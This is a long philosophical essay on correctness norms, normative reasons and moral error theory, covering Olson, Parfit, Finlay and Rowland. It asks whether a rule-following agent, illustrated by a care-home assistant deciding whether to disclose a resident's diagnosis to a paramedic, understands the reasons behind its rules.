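# Following correctness norms and understanding normative reasons

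## Correctness, reasons and understanding: what the question asks

Normative reasons are considerations that count in favour of an action, a belief or an attitude. The fact that a road is icy is a reason to drive slowly, and the fact that a child is drowning is a reason to jump in. But people do many things because a rule makes them correct, and a person can follow a rule for a lifetime without seeing any reason for it beyond the rule itself. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent understands normative reasons, and moral reasons in particular. Artificial agents sharpen the disagreement, because a developer can get a machine to meet a standard without settling whether it understands what the standard is for.

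Suppose a visitor to a care home asks an assistant, either a person or software at the front desk, what is wrong with one of the residents. The house rule forbids disclosing a diagnosis without the resident's consent and makes no exception for emergencies. The resident has not consented, so the assistant declines to answer. Later the resident is lying unconscious in the corridor, and a paramedic asks the same question. The paramedic needs to know that the resident has diabetes and takes insulin, but the resident still has not consented and now can't.

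Nearly everyone will agree that the assistant ought to tell the paramedic, but whether it does so is, on its own, poor evidence of whether it understands why it should. If it refuses again, it has applied the rule correctly but failed the resident. If it speaks up, it may only be following another memorised rule, that paramedics get whatever they ask for, in which case it would also have told an off-duty paramedic who was merely curious. A human assistant might understand perfectly well why she should speak and still refuse because she is afraid of losing her job.

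### Conforming to a norm and following it

The house rule is a correctness norm, meaning a standard by which a move, act or statement counts as correct or incorrect. The rules of chess, grammar and etiquette are also correctness norms. In *Authoritative Normativity*, McPherson and Plunkett (2024) use the word "norm" very broadly, for anything from the instructions in a cookbook to the requirements of morality. On their view, it takes very little for a standard to exist. There is a norm of always chewing gum while reading the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, in the sense that a reader can meet it or fail to meet it, whether or not anyone cares about it.

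An agent conforms to a norm when it does what the norm requires. Even the locked filing cabinet in the care-home office conforms to the confidentiality rule. To follow the norm, an agent has to do what it requires because of the norm, and the difficulty lies in explaining that "because". *Following Rules of Nature, not the Pedestrian Muse* quotes the philosopher Masuhiro Yamada, who imagines someone following a rule to raise her arm every five seconds and asks what remains if we subtract the mere rising of her arm at those intervals.

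*What Is It to Follow a Rule?* defends the natural answer, that an agent follows a rule if and only if it intends to act in accordance with the rule and then acts on that intention. This account faces two well-known difficulties. Sceptical arguments that go back to Ludwig Wittgenstein and Saul Kripke suggest that a rule requires more than any intention could contain. For example, the house rule covers a resident's cousin who writes in from abroad, even though the assistant has never thought about him. Paul Boghossian objects that the account leads to a regress. The house rule has the form "if there is no consent, do not disclose", so to act on it the assistant must notice that there is no consent and infer that it should not disclose. If inferring is itself a matter of following a rule, the assistant needs a further intention to follow that rule, and then a further inference to apply it,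 without end.

Both difficulties arise for people as much as for machines, so they are not special reasons to doubt that a machine can "really" follow a rule. On a looser reading of "because", the norm need only be part of what explains the behaviour. If the refusals stop once someone removes the rule from the assistant's instructions, the rule plausibly produced them. The intentional account requires more, and it is disputed whether software could have intentions at all. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a being with no conscious experience could have them. On this view, having an intention means having a plan and working out how to carry it out, which need not feel like anything.

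### Reasons that favour and reasons that explain

An assistant that follows the rule can cite it when asked why it kept quiet, but whether there was good reason to keep quiet is a separate question. Normative reasons are usually defined in T. M. Scanlon's terms, where a reason is "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016, revised 2024) distinguishes two roles for such reasons: they explain what someone ought to do, and they are what it is appropriate to consider when deciding. A single reason favours an act only to some extent, or *pro tanto*. For example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. What one ought to do depends on whether either reason defeats the other.

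With the paramedic at the door, the danger to the resident's life is a reason to tell the paramedic about her illness, and her missing consent seems to be a reason not to. The missing consent may still count but be the weaker reason, in which case philosophers say it is outweighed. Or it may not count here at all, because asking for consent is meant to let the resident control who knows about her illness, and she can't do that while unconscious. Philosophers then say the reason is undercut. The assistant tells the paramedic in either case, but the difference may matter later, since an outweighed reason can leave the assistant owing the resident an explanation when she wakes up. An agent that had only the verdict couldn't tell the two cases apart.

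Why the assistant in fact acted is a separate question. The encyclopedia distinguishes normative reasons from motivating reasons, which are the considerations in light of which someone acts, and from explanatory reasons, which account for the act without necessarily favouring it or having guided the agent. Its example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. Nothing favours the killing, but her supposed infidelity motivates him, and his belief in it explains the act. The care-home assistant who tells the paramedic might be motivated by the danger to the resident, in which case the normative and motivating reasons coincide. It might also be motivated by the thought that a supervisor is watching. For a machine, the best explanation might mention a line of code or a batch of training examples, which no one would offer as a consideration in favour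 of telling the paramedic.

Facts that the agent cannot know complicate the question. Judith Thomson imagined someone who comes home and flips a light switch, which by a freak coincidence causes a flash that badly burns a neighbour. The burn seems to count strongly against flipping the switch, yet it is hard to accept that the person ought to have left it alone. Some philosophers conclude that only facts within an agent's view bear on what it ought to do. Others distinguish two senses of "ought", one relative to all the facts and one relative to what the agent knows or believes. The agent's own information seems the fairer standard for judging its understanding. An assistant that receives only the typed message "a man at the door is asking for the diagnosis" has not overlooked a reason if the message gave no sign of it.

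### Weak and authoritative normativity

Suppose two people are playing chess against the clock, under the rule that a player whose time runs out loses. One of them collapses. Her opponent gets up to help her, and his clock runs down. By the standards of chess he has lost, but nobody thinks he really ought to have stayed in his chair and made his move.

Any standard has weak normativity just because things can meet it or fail to meet it. The rules of chess have this status, and so does the requirement to help someone who has collapsed. Most people think that the requirement to help also has authoritative normativity, the status of what one really ought to do, whatever rules are in place. McPherson and Plunkett call the weak kind "generic"; in earlier work they called it "formal" and the authoritative kind "robust". The contrast is familiar from ordinary life. As Gerritsen (2022) observes,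 people live under moral norms, etiquette and the law all at once, and have the impression that some norms matter for what they ought to do while others may be ignored.

The extra status is surprisingly hard to define. A norm is not authoritative just because it binds people regardless of what they want, since the rules of a children's club can do that too. Suppose a seven-year-old's treehouse club requires everyone in the treehouse to wear a hat at all times. An adult who puts his bare head through the door to announce dinner has broken the rule, even if he doesn't care about it. McPherson and Plunkett take this point from Philippa Foot, who made a similar one about etiquette. Defining an authoritative ought as one that takes everything into account doesn't help either, because one can also ask what the treehouse rules require in light of all the facts, and the answer will have no more authority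 than before.

McPherson and Plunkett don't think that morality is authoritative by definition, either. In their example, someone concludes that morality requires her to stay and help, while the prudent thing is to take the money and run. She then asks what she ought to do, given all this. Her question makes sense, and she isn't asking for another moral or prudential verdict, since she already has both.

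The word "reason" covers both sides of the same distinction. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* treated the British custom of shaking hands on first meeting as a normative reason to shake hands in Britain. Many people would agree but could still wonder whether this reason has any more authority than the one about the hat. The phrase "counts in favour" doesn't settle this, because one can always ask whether the consideration counts in favour only according to some standard or does so independently of any standard.

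Philosophers also distinguish reducible from irreducible reasons. A reason is reducible if its favouring an act consists in facts about rules, roles, conventions or desires. Murphy (2020), in *Why Epistemic Reductionism Won't Save the Moral Error Theorist*, gives the example of Lionel Messi, who has reason not to handle the ball simply because doing so would violate the rules of soccer. A reason is irreducible if its favouring an act does not consist in any such fact. Jonas Olson (2017) describes an irreducible reason as a fact that favours or justifies an act in a way that does not come down to the act's serving some end. He calls reasons like Messi's "reasons reducible to correctness norms". Olson is a moral error theorist, who holds that moral claims commit us to irreducible reasons and that no such reasons exist.

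It is a substantive claim that reducible reasons are the weak ones and irreducible reasons the authoritative ones, and some philosophers reject it. Followers of David Hume, for instance, trace all reasons back to desires. McPherson and Plunkett see nothing incoherent in a Humean view on which some of those desire-based reasons settle what one really ought to do.

### Three questions

Someone who says that a machine "doesn't understand moral reasons, it only follows rules" might mean that rules supply no genuine reasons, so there is nothing in them to understand. They might mean that rules do contain reasons, but that seeing them takes more than rule-following, such as being able to say what a rule is for. Or they might have a particular machine in mind and think it would handle the paramedic case badly. These claims are about different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for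 the others.

Which reasons count as normative is a question about reasons, and no test of an agent could answer it. What it takes to understand a normative reason is a separate question, which people can dispute even when they agree on every example of a reason. Whether a given agent has that understanding is partly an empirical question, but any test for it must assume an account of what understanding is. Joris Graff's Utrecht thesis is mainly about agents. In *Decision-makers without Reasons*, he asks whether AI systems can respond properly to moral reasons, and according to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, he doubts that systems as currently developed can carefully weigh up values, norms and interests. That doubt is compatible with almost any view about what reasons are.

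Understanding a reason also differs from having the concept of a reason and from acting on one. Semler uses a rough account on which having a concept means being able to apply it appropriately and accurately. Toddlers act but lack moral concepts. For Semler, responding to moral reasons involves noticing the morally relevant features of a situation, taking them as considerations for or against an act, and being able to change one's decision accordingly. A person can do one of these without another. One person may know that causing pain counts against an act but be bad at reading pain in faces. Another may see that a shortcut home would injure a bystander but give that fact no weight.

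It is less clear that acting on a reason requires having the concept of a reason. Some philosophers hold that anyone who acts for a reason must take something to count in favour of the act. Others reply that animals and young children seem to act for reasons without being able to represent their actions as good. If that is right, a care-home dog that barks for help when a resident falls may be acting on a reason without having the concept of a reason.

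Semler describes someone who recognises moral reasons, weighs them and acts accordingly, perhaps by consulting a moral rulebook, without understanding any of it. This person has much that the filing cabinet lacks, but doesn't grasp why those considerations matter or how they connect with one another and with possible actions. Borrowing from Alison Hills, Semler spells out this grasp as a set of abilities to explain and to draw conclusions. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler imagines future machines that act from morality rather than merely in accordance with it. The care-home assistant with the rulebook falls between the two, because it takes account of the right considerations but could not say why they are the right ones.

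Suppose that an assistant grasps only what the confidentiality rule requires and how it applies to new cases. If rules supply normative reasons in the full sense, and understanding takes no more than this grasp, then the assistant understands some normative reasons. If understanding takes no more than this but rules supply reasons with only weak normativity, then it understands normative reasons only in that weak sense. If only irreducible reasons count as normative, it understands none, because it grasps no reasons of that kind. The answer is also no, on any view of reasons, if understanding requires something the assistant lacks, such as feeling. An assistant that also sees why the danger to the resident's life matters has a better claim to understand normative reasons, provided that this danger is a reason of the kind that counts. An error theorist who counts only irreducible reasons as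 normative must deny that even this assistant understands any, and must say the same of the best nurse in the building, because on this view no such reasons exist, though the nurse may know exactly what one would be.

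## The view that only irreducible reasons are normative

On the strictest view, only irreducible reasons are normative, so the house rule gives the care-home assistant no normative reason to keep quiet, and neither does its job or anything it wants. Some philosophers who hold this view are moral realists, who think that irreducible reasons exist and that people often recognise them. Others, like Olson, are error theorists, who think that no such reasons exist.

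### Two senses of "normative"

Derek Parfit, one of the realists, pointed out in *On What Matters* (2011) that people call claims normative in two senses. A claim is normative in the rule-implying sense if it implies that something is correct or incorrect, or allowed or forbidden, according to some rule. It is normative in the reason-implying sense if it implies that someone has a reason to do, believe or feel something. "You've misspelled 'receive'" is normative in the rule-implying sense, but it may not be in the reason-implying sense, since someone writing a shopping list may have no reason to spell properly. Parfit thought the reason-implying sense was the important one. He also thought that nobody could usefully define "reason" in other words, and could at best get people to think thoughts that contain the concept, such as that we always have a reason to want to avoid being in agony.

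J. L. Mackie, whose *Ethics* (1977) started the modern debate about error theory, had a similar idea of what moral facts would have to be like, but he didn't believe there were any. He argued that such facts would need to be objectively prescriptive, making demands that people cannot escape. Ronald Dworkin complained that this was too metaphorical, and Jonas Olson's chapter in *New Waves in Metaethics* (2011) tries to put it literally. On Olson's reading, Mackie objected to what Olson calls categorical reasons, which hold for a person regardless of her desires, her role or the activity she has joined. On this reading, Mackie accepted that chess players ought not to move the rook diagonally.

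However, a reason that holds regardless of what a person wants is not necessarily categorical. Stephen Finlay, who thinks that all reasons are reducible, says that a fact is a reason for an act, relative to some end, if it explains why the act would help bring about that end. The end need not be the agent's own. Relative to the end of relieving poverty, a miser has a reason to give away a fifth of his income even if he hates the idea. Finlay adds that this reason will matter to the miser only if he cares about poverty. Olson replies that a categorical reason has to matter whether or not he cares.

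Olson's later book, *Moral Error Theory* (2014), emphasises what the favouring consists in. According to Daan Evers's review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a fact favours an act irreducibly when the favouring does not consist in the fact explaining why the act would help to satisfy a desire, comply with a norm or fulfil a role.

The danger to the unconscious resident can be an irreducible reason to tell the paramedic about her diabetes, even though telling him might also satisfy the assistant's wish to help, comply with some emergency protocol and be part of the assistant's job. Whether it is irreducible depends on whether the danger's counting in favour of telling him *consists in* any of these things. A realist will say that it doesn't, because the danger would still favour telling him if there were no wish, protocol or job.

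Olson treats claims about games differently, as claims about reducible reasons. On his account, a chess player's reason not to move the rook diagonally, like Messi's reason not to handle the ball, is just the fact that the rules forbid it. A soccer player under pressure has some reason not to pass back to his own goalkeeper, and that reason is just the fact that such passes tend to give the other side chances to score, given that one aim of the game is to prevent goals. The same is true of grammar and etiquette. To call a sentence ungrammatical is to say that it falls short of a certain standard, which does not settle whether anyone has an irreducible reason to meet that standard.

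These reasons do not depend on desires either. A soldier who has no wish to obey a general and nothing to gain by it still has a reason to obey, because obeying one's superiors is part of being a soldier. Olson calls such norms immanent, because whether they give reasons depends on a role or an activity. Moral norms would have to be transcendent, giving everyone reasons regardless of role or activity.

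Olson treats desire-based reasons the same way. People might say that there was reason for Hitler to invade Britain, meaning only that he wanted to win the war and that an invasion would have made this more likely. Olson grants that a claim reduced in this way is no longer normative, and he thinks it shouldn't be. If he said instead that everyone really ought to take the means to their ends, he would be accepting an irreducible reason. So he keeps the word "reason" for these cases but gives up the idea that anything counts in favour of the act. Philosophers who think rules have a weak normativity of their own will say that he gives up too much.

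### Olson's argument

Olson uses the definition to argue that moral facts would be "queer", Mackie's word for metaphysically strange. The argument runs as follows.

1. If there are moral facts, then some facts favour certain ways of acting, and this favouring is irreducibly normative.
2. Irreducibly normative favouring is queer.
3. So moral facts entail queer relations.
4. If moral facts entail queer relations, then moral facts are queer.
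5. So moral facts are queer.

Mackie also gave other arguments for the same conclusion. One assumes that anyone who knew a moral fact would automatically have some motivation to act on it, which Olson thinks is far from clear. Olson also rejects the arguments based on how moral facts depend on natural ones and how anyone could know about them, and accepts only the argument from irreducible normativity.

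Even this argument doesn't show that there are no moral facts, since strange things sometimes exist. Olson therefore adds an explanation of why people would believe in moral facts even if there weren't any. Norms against stealing and cheating help people trust one another and cooperate, which helps them survive. Seeing others suffer also distresses most people, which inclines them to think that hurting the innocent is wrong for everyone. If this is enough to explain moral belief, then a theory without moral facts explains as much as one with them and is simpler.

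Olson agrees that the preference for simpler theories is itself a norm, but he says it is an immanent one. The simpler theory is better by a standard that most philosophers and scientists accept, much as a move can be better by the standards of chess. This saves him from contradicting himself, but it also limits what he can say to his opponents. If a realist asks whether she really ought to prefer the simpler theory, whatever standards people accept, he can't say yes.

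Many people are also more certain that torturing children for fun is wrong than they are of anything in metaphysics. Olson answers that his explanation predicts this certainty, because norms against such acts matter so much to cooperation. That is fair, but a realist would expect the same certainty, so at best it favours neither side.

Evers raises a more awkward problem. Olson admits that realists may reasonably deny that irreducible favouring is strange. William FitzPatrick, whose chapter opens *New Waves in Metaethics*, defends moral facts of this kind. If neither side can settle whether such favouring is strange, and the simpler explanation of moral belief decides the matter, the queerness seems to add nothing to the argument. Evers appears to be right. Someone who finds irreducible reasons familiar would need to hear why the simpler explanation is also the better one, and calling the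 reasons queer doesn't explain that.

### Are moral claims about irreducible reasons?

Olson's opening premise, which he calls the conceptual claim, is that moral facts entail irreducible reasons. This is separate from the view that only irreducible reasons are normative. One could accept that view and still deny that moral claims are about irreducible reasons. Morality would then be a set of correctness norms that people take unusually seriously. Olson has to show that when people call something wrong, they mean more than that it violates such a norm.

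He begins with the fact that an opponent and a defender of abortion will go on arguing even when each thinks the other starts from different moral principles. If each were only reporting what her own standard implies, both could be right, and it would be hard to see what they were arguing about. Finlay answers that most moral conversation takes place between people who share their basic values, so they can leave the standard unstated, as people do when they say it's noon without naming the time zone. He adds that when people's values differ, leaving out the standard is a way of demanding that the other person adopt it.

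Olson thinks Finlay underestimates how deep ordinary disagreements go. Olson's examples are disagreements between socialists and neoliberals, and between vegetarians who rank animal suffering with human suffering and people who think humans are special. Evers finds this weak. The vegetarian and her opponent may well share enough values to make an argument worth having. They might both hate cruelty, for example, and disagree about whether a dairy farm is cruel. Settling the matter would require cases where people share almost no values and still argue as though one of them must be wrong, and it isn't obvious how common those are.

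Olson also compares two remarks, "It is bad manners to eat peas with a spoon" and "It is morally wrong to cheat on your tax declaration". Neither mentions a standard, but the remark about tax has far more force. Finlay explains this by saying that we care more about moral standards than about table manners. Olson objects that a tax cheat who didn't care about the moral standard could then dismiss the criticism as easily as someone who didn't care about table manners. Finlay can reply that even if the cheat dismisses it, the rest of us will still hold him to the standard because we care about it. But Finlay can't say that the cheat has overlooked something that counts against cheating regardless of what anyone cares about, which is what Olson thinks people mean.

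Olson next argues that moral talk evolved to coordinate and regulate behaviour, and that it would do this better if people took it to be about irreducible reasons than if they took it to be about what serves some end. Evers doubts that the belief in irreducible reasons would add much. Olson accepts that emotion backs moral judgement, and emotion is probably a much stronger motive than any belief about objectivity. Evers also imagines someone who thinks that the rules of etiquette are not man-made. Whether she would follow them more faithfully might depend on whether her neighbours punished lapses. Olson is also drawn to the idea that moral claims convey commands, which could motivate people by themselves.

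His last argument is that standard-relative readings make the deepest moral claims trivial. For Finlay, "In order that *e*, you ought to do *X*" means roughly that *e* is more likely if you do *X* than if you do something else. The utilitarian's most basic claim is that one ought not to perform acts that fail to maximise happiness. She doesn't derive this claim from any deeper standard, so the only end available is the one the claim itself describes, which is not performing such acts. The claim then means that not performing such acts makes it more likely that one does not perform them, which is trivially true and not what utilitarians mean.

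Olson draws further consequences from Finlay's analysis. No fundamental moral standard could be incorrect, since each is trivially correct relative to itself. A utilitarian and a Kantian would not be disagreeing about the truth of any single claim. And nobody could learn anything from being told which fundamental standard is correct, although people agonise over this question. Finlay could avoid these results by analysing fundamental moral claims differently, but then he would need two theories of moral language where his rivals need one.

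Evers replies that a claim can be trivial without seeming so to the person who makes it. When people wonder which moral standard is correct, they may be wondering which one fits their own most fundamental values, and they may not know what those values amount to. Someone might find out that she was a utilitarian all along. This explains well enough why the question seems hard and the answer informative. It explains disagreement less well, because if the utilitarian and the Kantian differ in their deepest values, each is asking about her own values.

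Evers concludes that there isn't yet enough evidence for the conceptual claim, and the arguments about manners and evolution do look inconclusive. The problem of triviality is harder to dismiss. People who ask whether their deepest principles are correct seem to want an answer they couldn't get from those principles, and irreducible reasons would at least be the right sort of thing to provide one.

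### Reasons for belief

Suppose the assistant reads in the resident's file that she has diabetes. Most people would say that it now ought to believe that she has diabetes, whether or not it wants to. If so, there may be irreducible reasons, and Olson can't reject moral reasons just for being irreducible. This is the parity argument, also known as the companions in guilt argument. Its premises are that if moral reasons are irreducible, so are epistemic reasons (reasons for belief), and that there are epistemic reasons. Rowland (2020), in *Moral Error Theory without Epistemic Error Theory*, calls it probably the most pressing problem for error theory.

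One way out, which Olson takes in his early work, is to say that "you ought to believe what the evidence supports" is only another correctness norm. He argues that evidence isn't normative, because it is just a fact that reliably indicates another fact, as smoke indicates fire, whether or not anyone ought to believe anything. Someone who wants true beliefs, or whose role is to inquire into something, has a reducible reason to follow the evidence. Olson's 2011 chapter says the same about logic. A person who believes that it is Tuesday, and that the clinic is open if it is Tuesday, has reason to believe that the clinic is open or to give up one of her earlier beliefs. For Olson, this means only that doing so is correct under a rule of reasoning, just as not moving a rook diagonally is correct under a rule of chess.

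Murphy explains that Olson changed the account in 2018. Olson now said that belief has a function, as the heart does, and that the function of belief is to help people find their way around by carrying correct information. Something is an epistemic reason for a belief if the belief, when based on it, would be to that extent well formed. The file is a reason to believe that the resident has diabetes because a belief based on the file would be working as beliefs are meant to work. Olson takes this reason to be reducible because it leaves open whether anyone ought to ensure that their beliefs work properly.

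Building on work by Ramon Das, Murphy turns Olson's remark about taxes against him. The claim "It is irrational to believe that Tony Blair is an alien" also has far more force than the remark about peas. If extra force shows that moral claims are about irreducible reasons, it shows the same for epistemic claims. Appealing to functions doesn't help Olson, because a function is one more standard that someone might decline to adopt. Murphy imagines a person who announces that he will no longer believe things but "shmelieve" them, without any concern for truth. This person has left the practice of believing, like a footballer who walks off the pitch and picks up the ball.

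Olson could answer that epistemic claims seem so hard to escape because nobody can stop believing. But then he has explained their force without irreducible reasons, and a reductionist about morality can do the same by pointing out that hardly anyone can stop living with other people. Murphy suggests an explanation of this kind, on which moral judgement has the function of supporting cooperation, and the norm against breaking promises serves that function. Olson objects that the function of moral judgement could at most determine how we should make moral judgements, whereas moral reasons are also reasons to act and to feel. Murphy answers that epistemic reasons range just as widely. For example, someone who wants to help a friend through a trauma may have an epistemic reason to ring another friend and find out how. Murphy claims only to have shown that an error theorist can't easily treat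 moral and epistemic reasons differently, not to have refuted error theory.

*The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023) attacks the reductions themselves. Suppose you want to pass a logic exam tomorrow but spend the evening watching television. If your reason to study is only your desire plus the fact that studying would help, the explanation must be that you didn't want to pass, wanted something else more, or didn't realise that studying would help. None of these is a failure of practical rationality, so the reduction leaves no basis for the charge that you acted irrationally. This is a real problem for the reduction, but Olson has already accepted it, since he denies that desire-based reasons are normative.

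The paper's next case is harder for Olson. Some friends at a party ask a Ouija board for the winning lottery numbers, after watching it get many ordinary questions wrong. One of them buys a ticket and believes that she will win. By stipulation, the board has a magical connection to lottery numbers that makes it always right about them. Her belief is still irrational, so good reasons for belief can't just be whatever leads to truth. Breathing also leads people to true beliefs, by keeping them alive, but nobody has an epistemic reason to breathe. A defender of Olson would have to specify the right way of leading to truth without appealing to the idea of a good reason.

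The paper also argues that the functional account, if it worked, would undermine moral error theory. David Copp has proposed that morality is a system of norms that helps people cope with the problem of living together, and that moral facts are natural facts about that system. If a function is enough to give us epistemic reasons, it is hard to see why the function Copp describes shouldn't give us moral ones. Olson can still insist that ordinary moral claims are about something more than such facts. But this is the conceptual claim again, and he would need evidence for it that doesn't also apply to claims about belief.

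Other error theorists accept that the two kinds of reason are on a par. Christopher Cowie suggested rejecting moral reasons but keeping epistemic reasons, strange as they are, because only denying epistemic reasons would be self-defeating. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* compares him to someone who rejects both ghosts and ghouls because she thinks spooky things don't exist. Once she has to admit that ghosts exist, she can't keep rejecting ghouls for being spooky. Bart Streumer rejects both kinds of reason, which implies that a person looking at her own hands has no reason to believe that she has hands. He thinks that nobody can really believe his theory, and that this explains why everyone finds it so implausible.

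Rowland, who had earlier defended the parity argument, looks for a version of error theory that does not apply to epistemic reasons. This version concerns only second-personal reasons, which people have because someone else has the authority to demand something of them. In an example from Stephen Darwall, Alice is standing on Beth's foot. Alice has a reason to move because pain is bad, and she would have it even if Beth had no authority to demand anything. She also has a second-personal reason to move, because Beth is entitled to demand it. Epistemic reasons are not second-personal. Fossils are a reason to believe that dinosaurs once existed, whether or not anyone is entitled to demand that we believe it.

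Rowland argues that moral wrongness requires second-personal reasons, because wrong acts are typically blameworthy and blaming someone means holding them to a demand. If these reasons are irreducible, people have the power to change what others really ought to do just by promising, consenting or commanding. David Hume thought promises so mysterious that they "may even be compared to transubstantiation or holy orders". Rowland adds that these powers are an extra kind of thing to believe in, as a witch's powers would be, and that someone can accept epistemic reasons without accepting these powers.

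Perhaps the powers are less mysterious than they sound. A grocer who raises the price of avocados gives her customers a reason to buy fewer. This isn't mysterious, because they already had a reason to buy fewer if the price went up. David Enoch thinks that promising and consenting work in the same way, except that they take effect only if the person intends them to. Rowland answers that this exception is the mysterious part. Whether it is depends on an intuition that Enoch evidently doesn't share, so Rowland's theory is in much the same position as Olson's, though it has the advantage that nobody has to give up reasons for belief.

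On Rowland's version, the care home resident's power to permit or refuse disclosure would give nobody an irreducible reason. The danger to her life could still give the assistant one, because it doesn't depend on anyone's authority to make demands. But Rowland concedes that reasons like this may not constitute morality. The danger might count in favour of telling the paramedic without making it morally wrong to stay silent.

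### The assistant that cites only the house rule

Suppose a neighbour asks the assistant about the resident's illness. The assistant refuses to tell him and, when he asks why, replies that the house rule forbids disclosure without consent. This is true, and it is normative in Parfit's rule-implying sense. But if the assistant means only that telling him would break the rule, on the strict view it has given the same sort of reason as a chess player who explains why she can't move her rook diagonally. It understands a correctness norm but has not yet shown that it understands any normative reason. Adding that keeping quiet is its job, or that it wants to keep its job, would not help, since Olson's definition excludes roles and desires as well as rules.

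The rule can still matter on the strict view, because the definition concerns how a fact favours an act and places no limit on which facts can do so. A nurse might give the neighbour the same answer, "the house rule forbids it", and mean that the residents moved in trusting the home to keep their illnesses private. A realist can say that the rule then matters because breaking it would betray the residents, and that this betrayal counts against telling the neighbour whether or not any rule forbids betrayal. So we can't tell from the answer alone which kind of reason the speaker has in mind.

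If the manager abolished the rule tonight, the nurse would say that she still shouldn't tell the neighbour, because the residents' trust would remain. An assistant that grasps only the rule would find nothing left that counts against telling him. If it also had a rule about respecting what residents expect, it would give the nurse's answer, but only until someone abolished that rule too. To grasp an irreducible reason, it would have to take something to count for or against an act without needing any rule to make it count. A realist would say that an assistant that can't do this is missing something real, but an error theorist would disagree because they think no such reasons exist.

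When the paramedic arrives, the assistant cites the rule again, and a colleague shouts that the resident could die. The assistant agrees that she could and asks which rule makes this relevant. A realist like Parfit would take the question to show that the assistant hasn't understood what the colleague is telling it, but someone who thinks that all reasons come from rules, roles or desires would find the question reasonable.

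## The view that conventions give reasons in a weak sense

On a less strict view, the house rule gives the assistant a weak reason to keep quiet. The rules of chess and the custom of wearing black to funerals give reasons of the same sort. People weigh these reasons and explain them to newcomers, whether or not anyone really ought to act on them. On this view, an assistant that cites the house rule to a nosy neighbour already understands a normative reason, though a weak one.

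### Etiquette and other norms

Immanuel Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which apply to people only if they want something, from categorical ones, which apply whatever they want. Someone who wants hot coffee should warm the jug first, but this advice doesn't apply to someone who doesn't mind it lukewarm. Moral requirements are categorical, and many philosophers have thought that this sets morality apart.

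Philippa Foot pointed out in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) that the requirements of etiquette, like those of morality, still apply to people who reject them. Etiquette requires that an invitation written in the third person be answered in the third person. A guest who thinks this is nonsense and writes back "Thanks, I'll be there" has still broken the rule. Foot concluded that moral judgements have no better claim to be categorical than judgements about etiquette.

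An obvious reply is that the guest can ask why he should bother with etiquette, whereas moral considerations necessarily give everyone a reason to act. But this reply no longer relies on categorical form, and it assumes that morality gives people reasons that etiquette doesn't, which is what needed explaining.

According to Gerritsen's *Demystifying Normativity* (2022), Foot herself did not count considerations of etiquette as reasons for action, though she allowed that there are things people "should" do according to etiquette. Gerritsen is willing to speak of reasons as well. A chess player might see some reason to push a pawn but a better one to get her king out of danger. She weighs these much as anyone weighs reasons, except that chess determines how much each one counts. Gerritsen adopts the phrase "reasons-of-a-kind" for such cases. There are chess reasons, fashion reasons and moral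 reasons, and one can ask of each kind whether it has any authority.

McPherson and Plunkett give the example of a treehouse rule about hats, which applies even to adults who don't care about it. They are inclined to think of norms as abstract objects, a little like numbers, which exist whether or not anyone has thought of them. On this view, people who start a convention adopt one of countless existing standards rather than create a new one.

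### Three ways to reduce a reason

Olson's definition of an irreducible reason rules out reasons that reduce to norms, desires or roles. Each of these three suggests a formula for a reducible reason, where R is a fact, A is an agent and φ is an act.

Reasons might reduce to standards, so that R is a reason for A to φ if and only if some standard applies to A and R helps to explain why φ-ing would be correct by that standard. On this view, whatever the guest wants, the fact that the invitation is in the third person is a reason for the guest to reply in the third person, because it explains why such a reply would be correct by the standards of etiquette.

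Reasons might instead reduce to desires, so that R is a reason for A to φ if and only if A has some desire and R helps to explain why φ-ing would help to satisfy it. For someone who wants hot coffee, the fact that the jug is cold is a reason to warm it. Finlay's version replaces the desire with an end, which need not be A's own.

The formula for roles is similar: R is a reason for A to φ if and only if A has some role and R helps to explain why φ-ing would be part of filling that role. Howard and Laskowski mention a father who should be at his child's graduation to live up to his commitments as a parent (*Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, 2023). By this formula, the fact that the ceremony is this afternoon is a reason for him to be there, because being there is part of being a father.

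None of these "if and only if" claims is a reduction by itself. Someone who believes in irreducible reasons could agree that a father has a reason to attend exactly when his role calls for it, and explain this by saying that his child's hope of seeing him there counts in favour of going, whatever his role. A reductionist has to add that R's being a reason is nothing more than what the right-hand side of the formula describes.

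We can also read each formula as a theory of all reasons or of just one kind. If they are theories of all reasons, they conflict. The scornful guest has a reason to reply in the third person under the formula for standards, but under the formula for desires he has one only if he wants to be invited again. If they describe different kinds of reason, they can all be true, and a single fact can satisfy all three. The resident's lack of consent, for example, makes silence correct under the house rule, explains why silence will help the assistant keep a job it may want, and makes silence part of doing that job.

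### What a convention adds

Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road. They pass safely if both drivers keep right or both keep left. In 1969, David Lewis understood conventions as solutions to coordination problems like this one, in which each person wants to do whatever the others are doing.

In a simple model, a driver gets a payoff of 1 for choosing the same side as the oncoming driver and 0 otherwise. If a proportion *p* of drivers keep right, the expected payoff is *p* for keeping right and 1 − *p* for keeping left. If 90% of drivers keep right, for example, these payoffs are 0.9 and 0.1. If drivers choose sides at random, both payoffs are 0.5, and the driver has no reason to prefer either side.

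The convention accounts for the difference between these two situations by raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9, which creates a gap of 0.8 between the options. This gap doesn't depend on anything about the right-hand side of the road, since the figures would be swapped in a country where 90% of drivers keep left.

The payoffs depend on what the driver wants. A driver who doesn't care whether he crashes gets 0 in every case, so even with the convention, neither side is better for him. A driver who wants to crash gets 1 for failing to match. For him, keeping right is worth 0.1 and keeping left is worth 0.9, because he can use the convention to predict where the oncoming cars will be. Yet for all these drivers, keeping left is equally incorrect by the standard "keep right". It is also incorrect on an empty road, where there is nobody to match. So the reason from the standard stays the same even when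 the reason from the driver's desires disappears or reverses.

A convention's importance need not depend on the driver's own desires. Nicholas Southwood's chapter in *New Waves in Metaethics* considers drivers in Singapore, who keep left. They accept that one mustn't knowingly endanger other people's lives, and given what everyone else does, keeping right would do so. In Southwood's analysis the convention only determines which behaviour counts as dangerous. If the life of the person in the oncoming car matters whatever the first driver wants, then even a driver who hopes to crash has a reason to follow the convention. A realist about irreducible reasons can accept all of this, since the reason's authority comes from the value of the life, while the convention determines which side to keep to.

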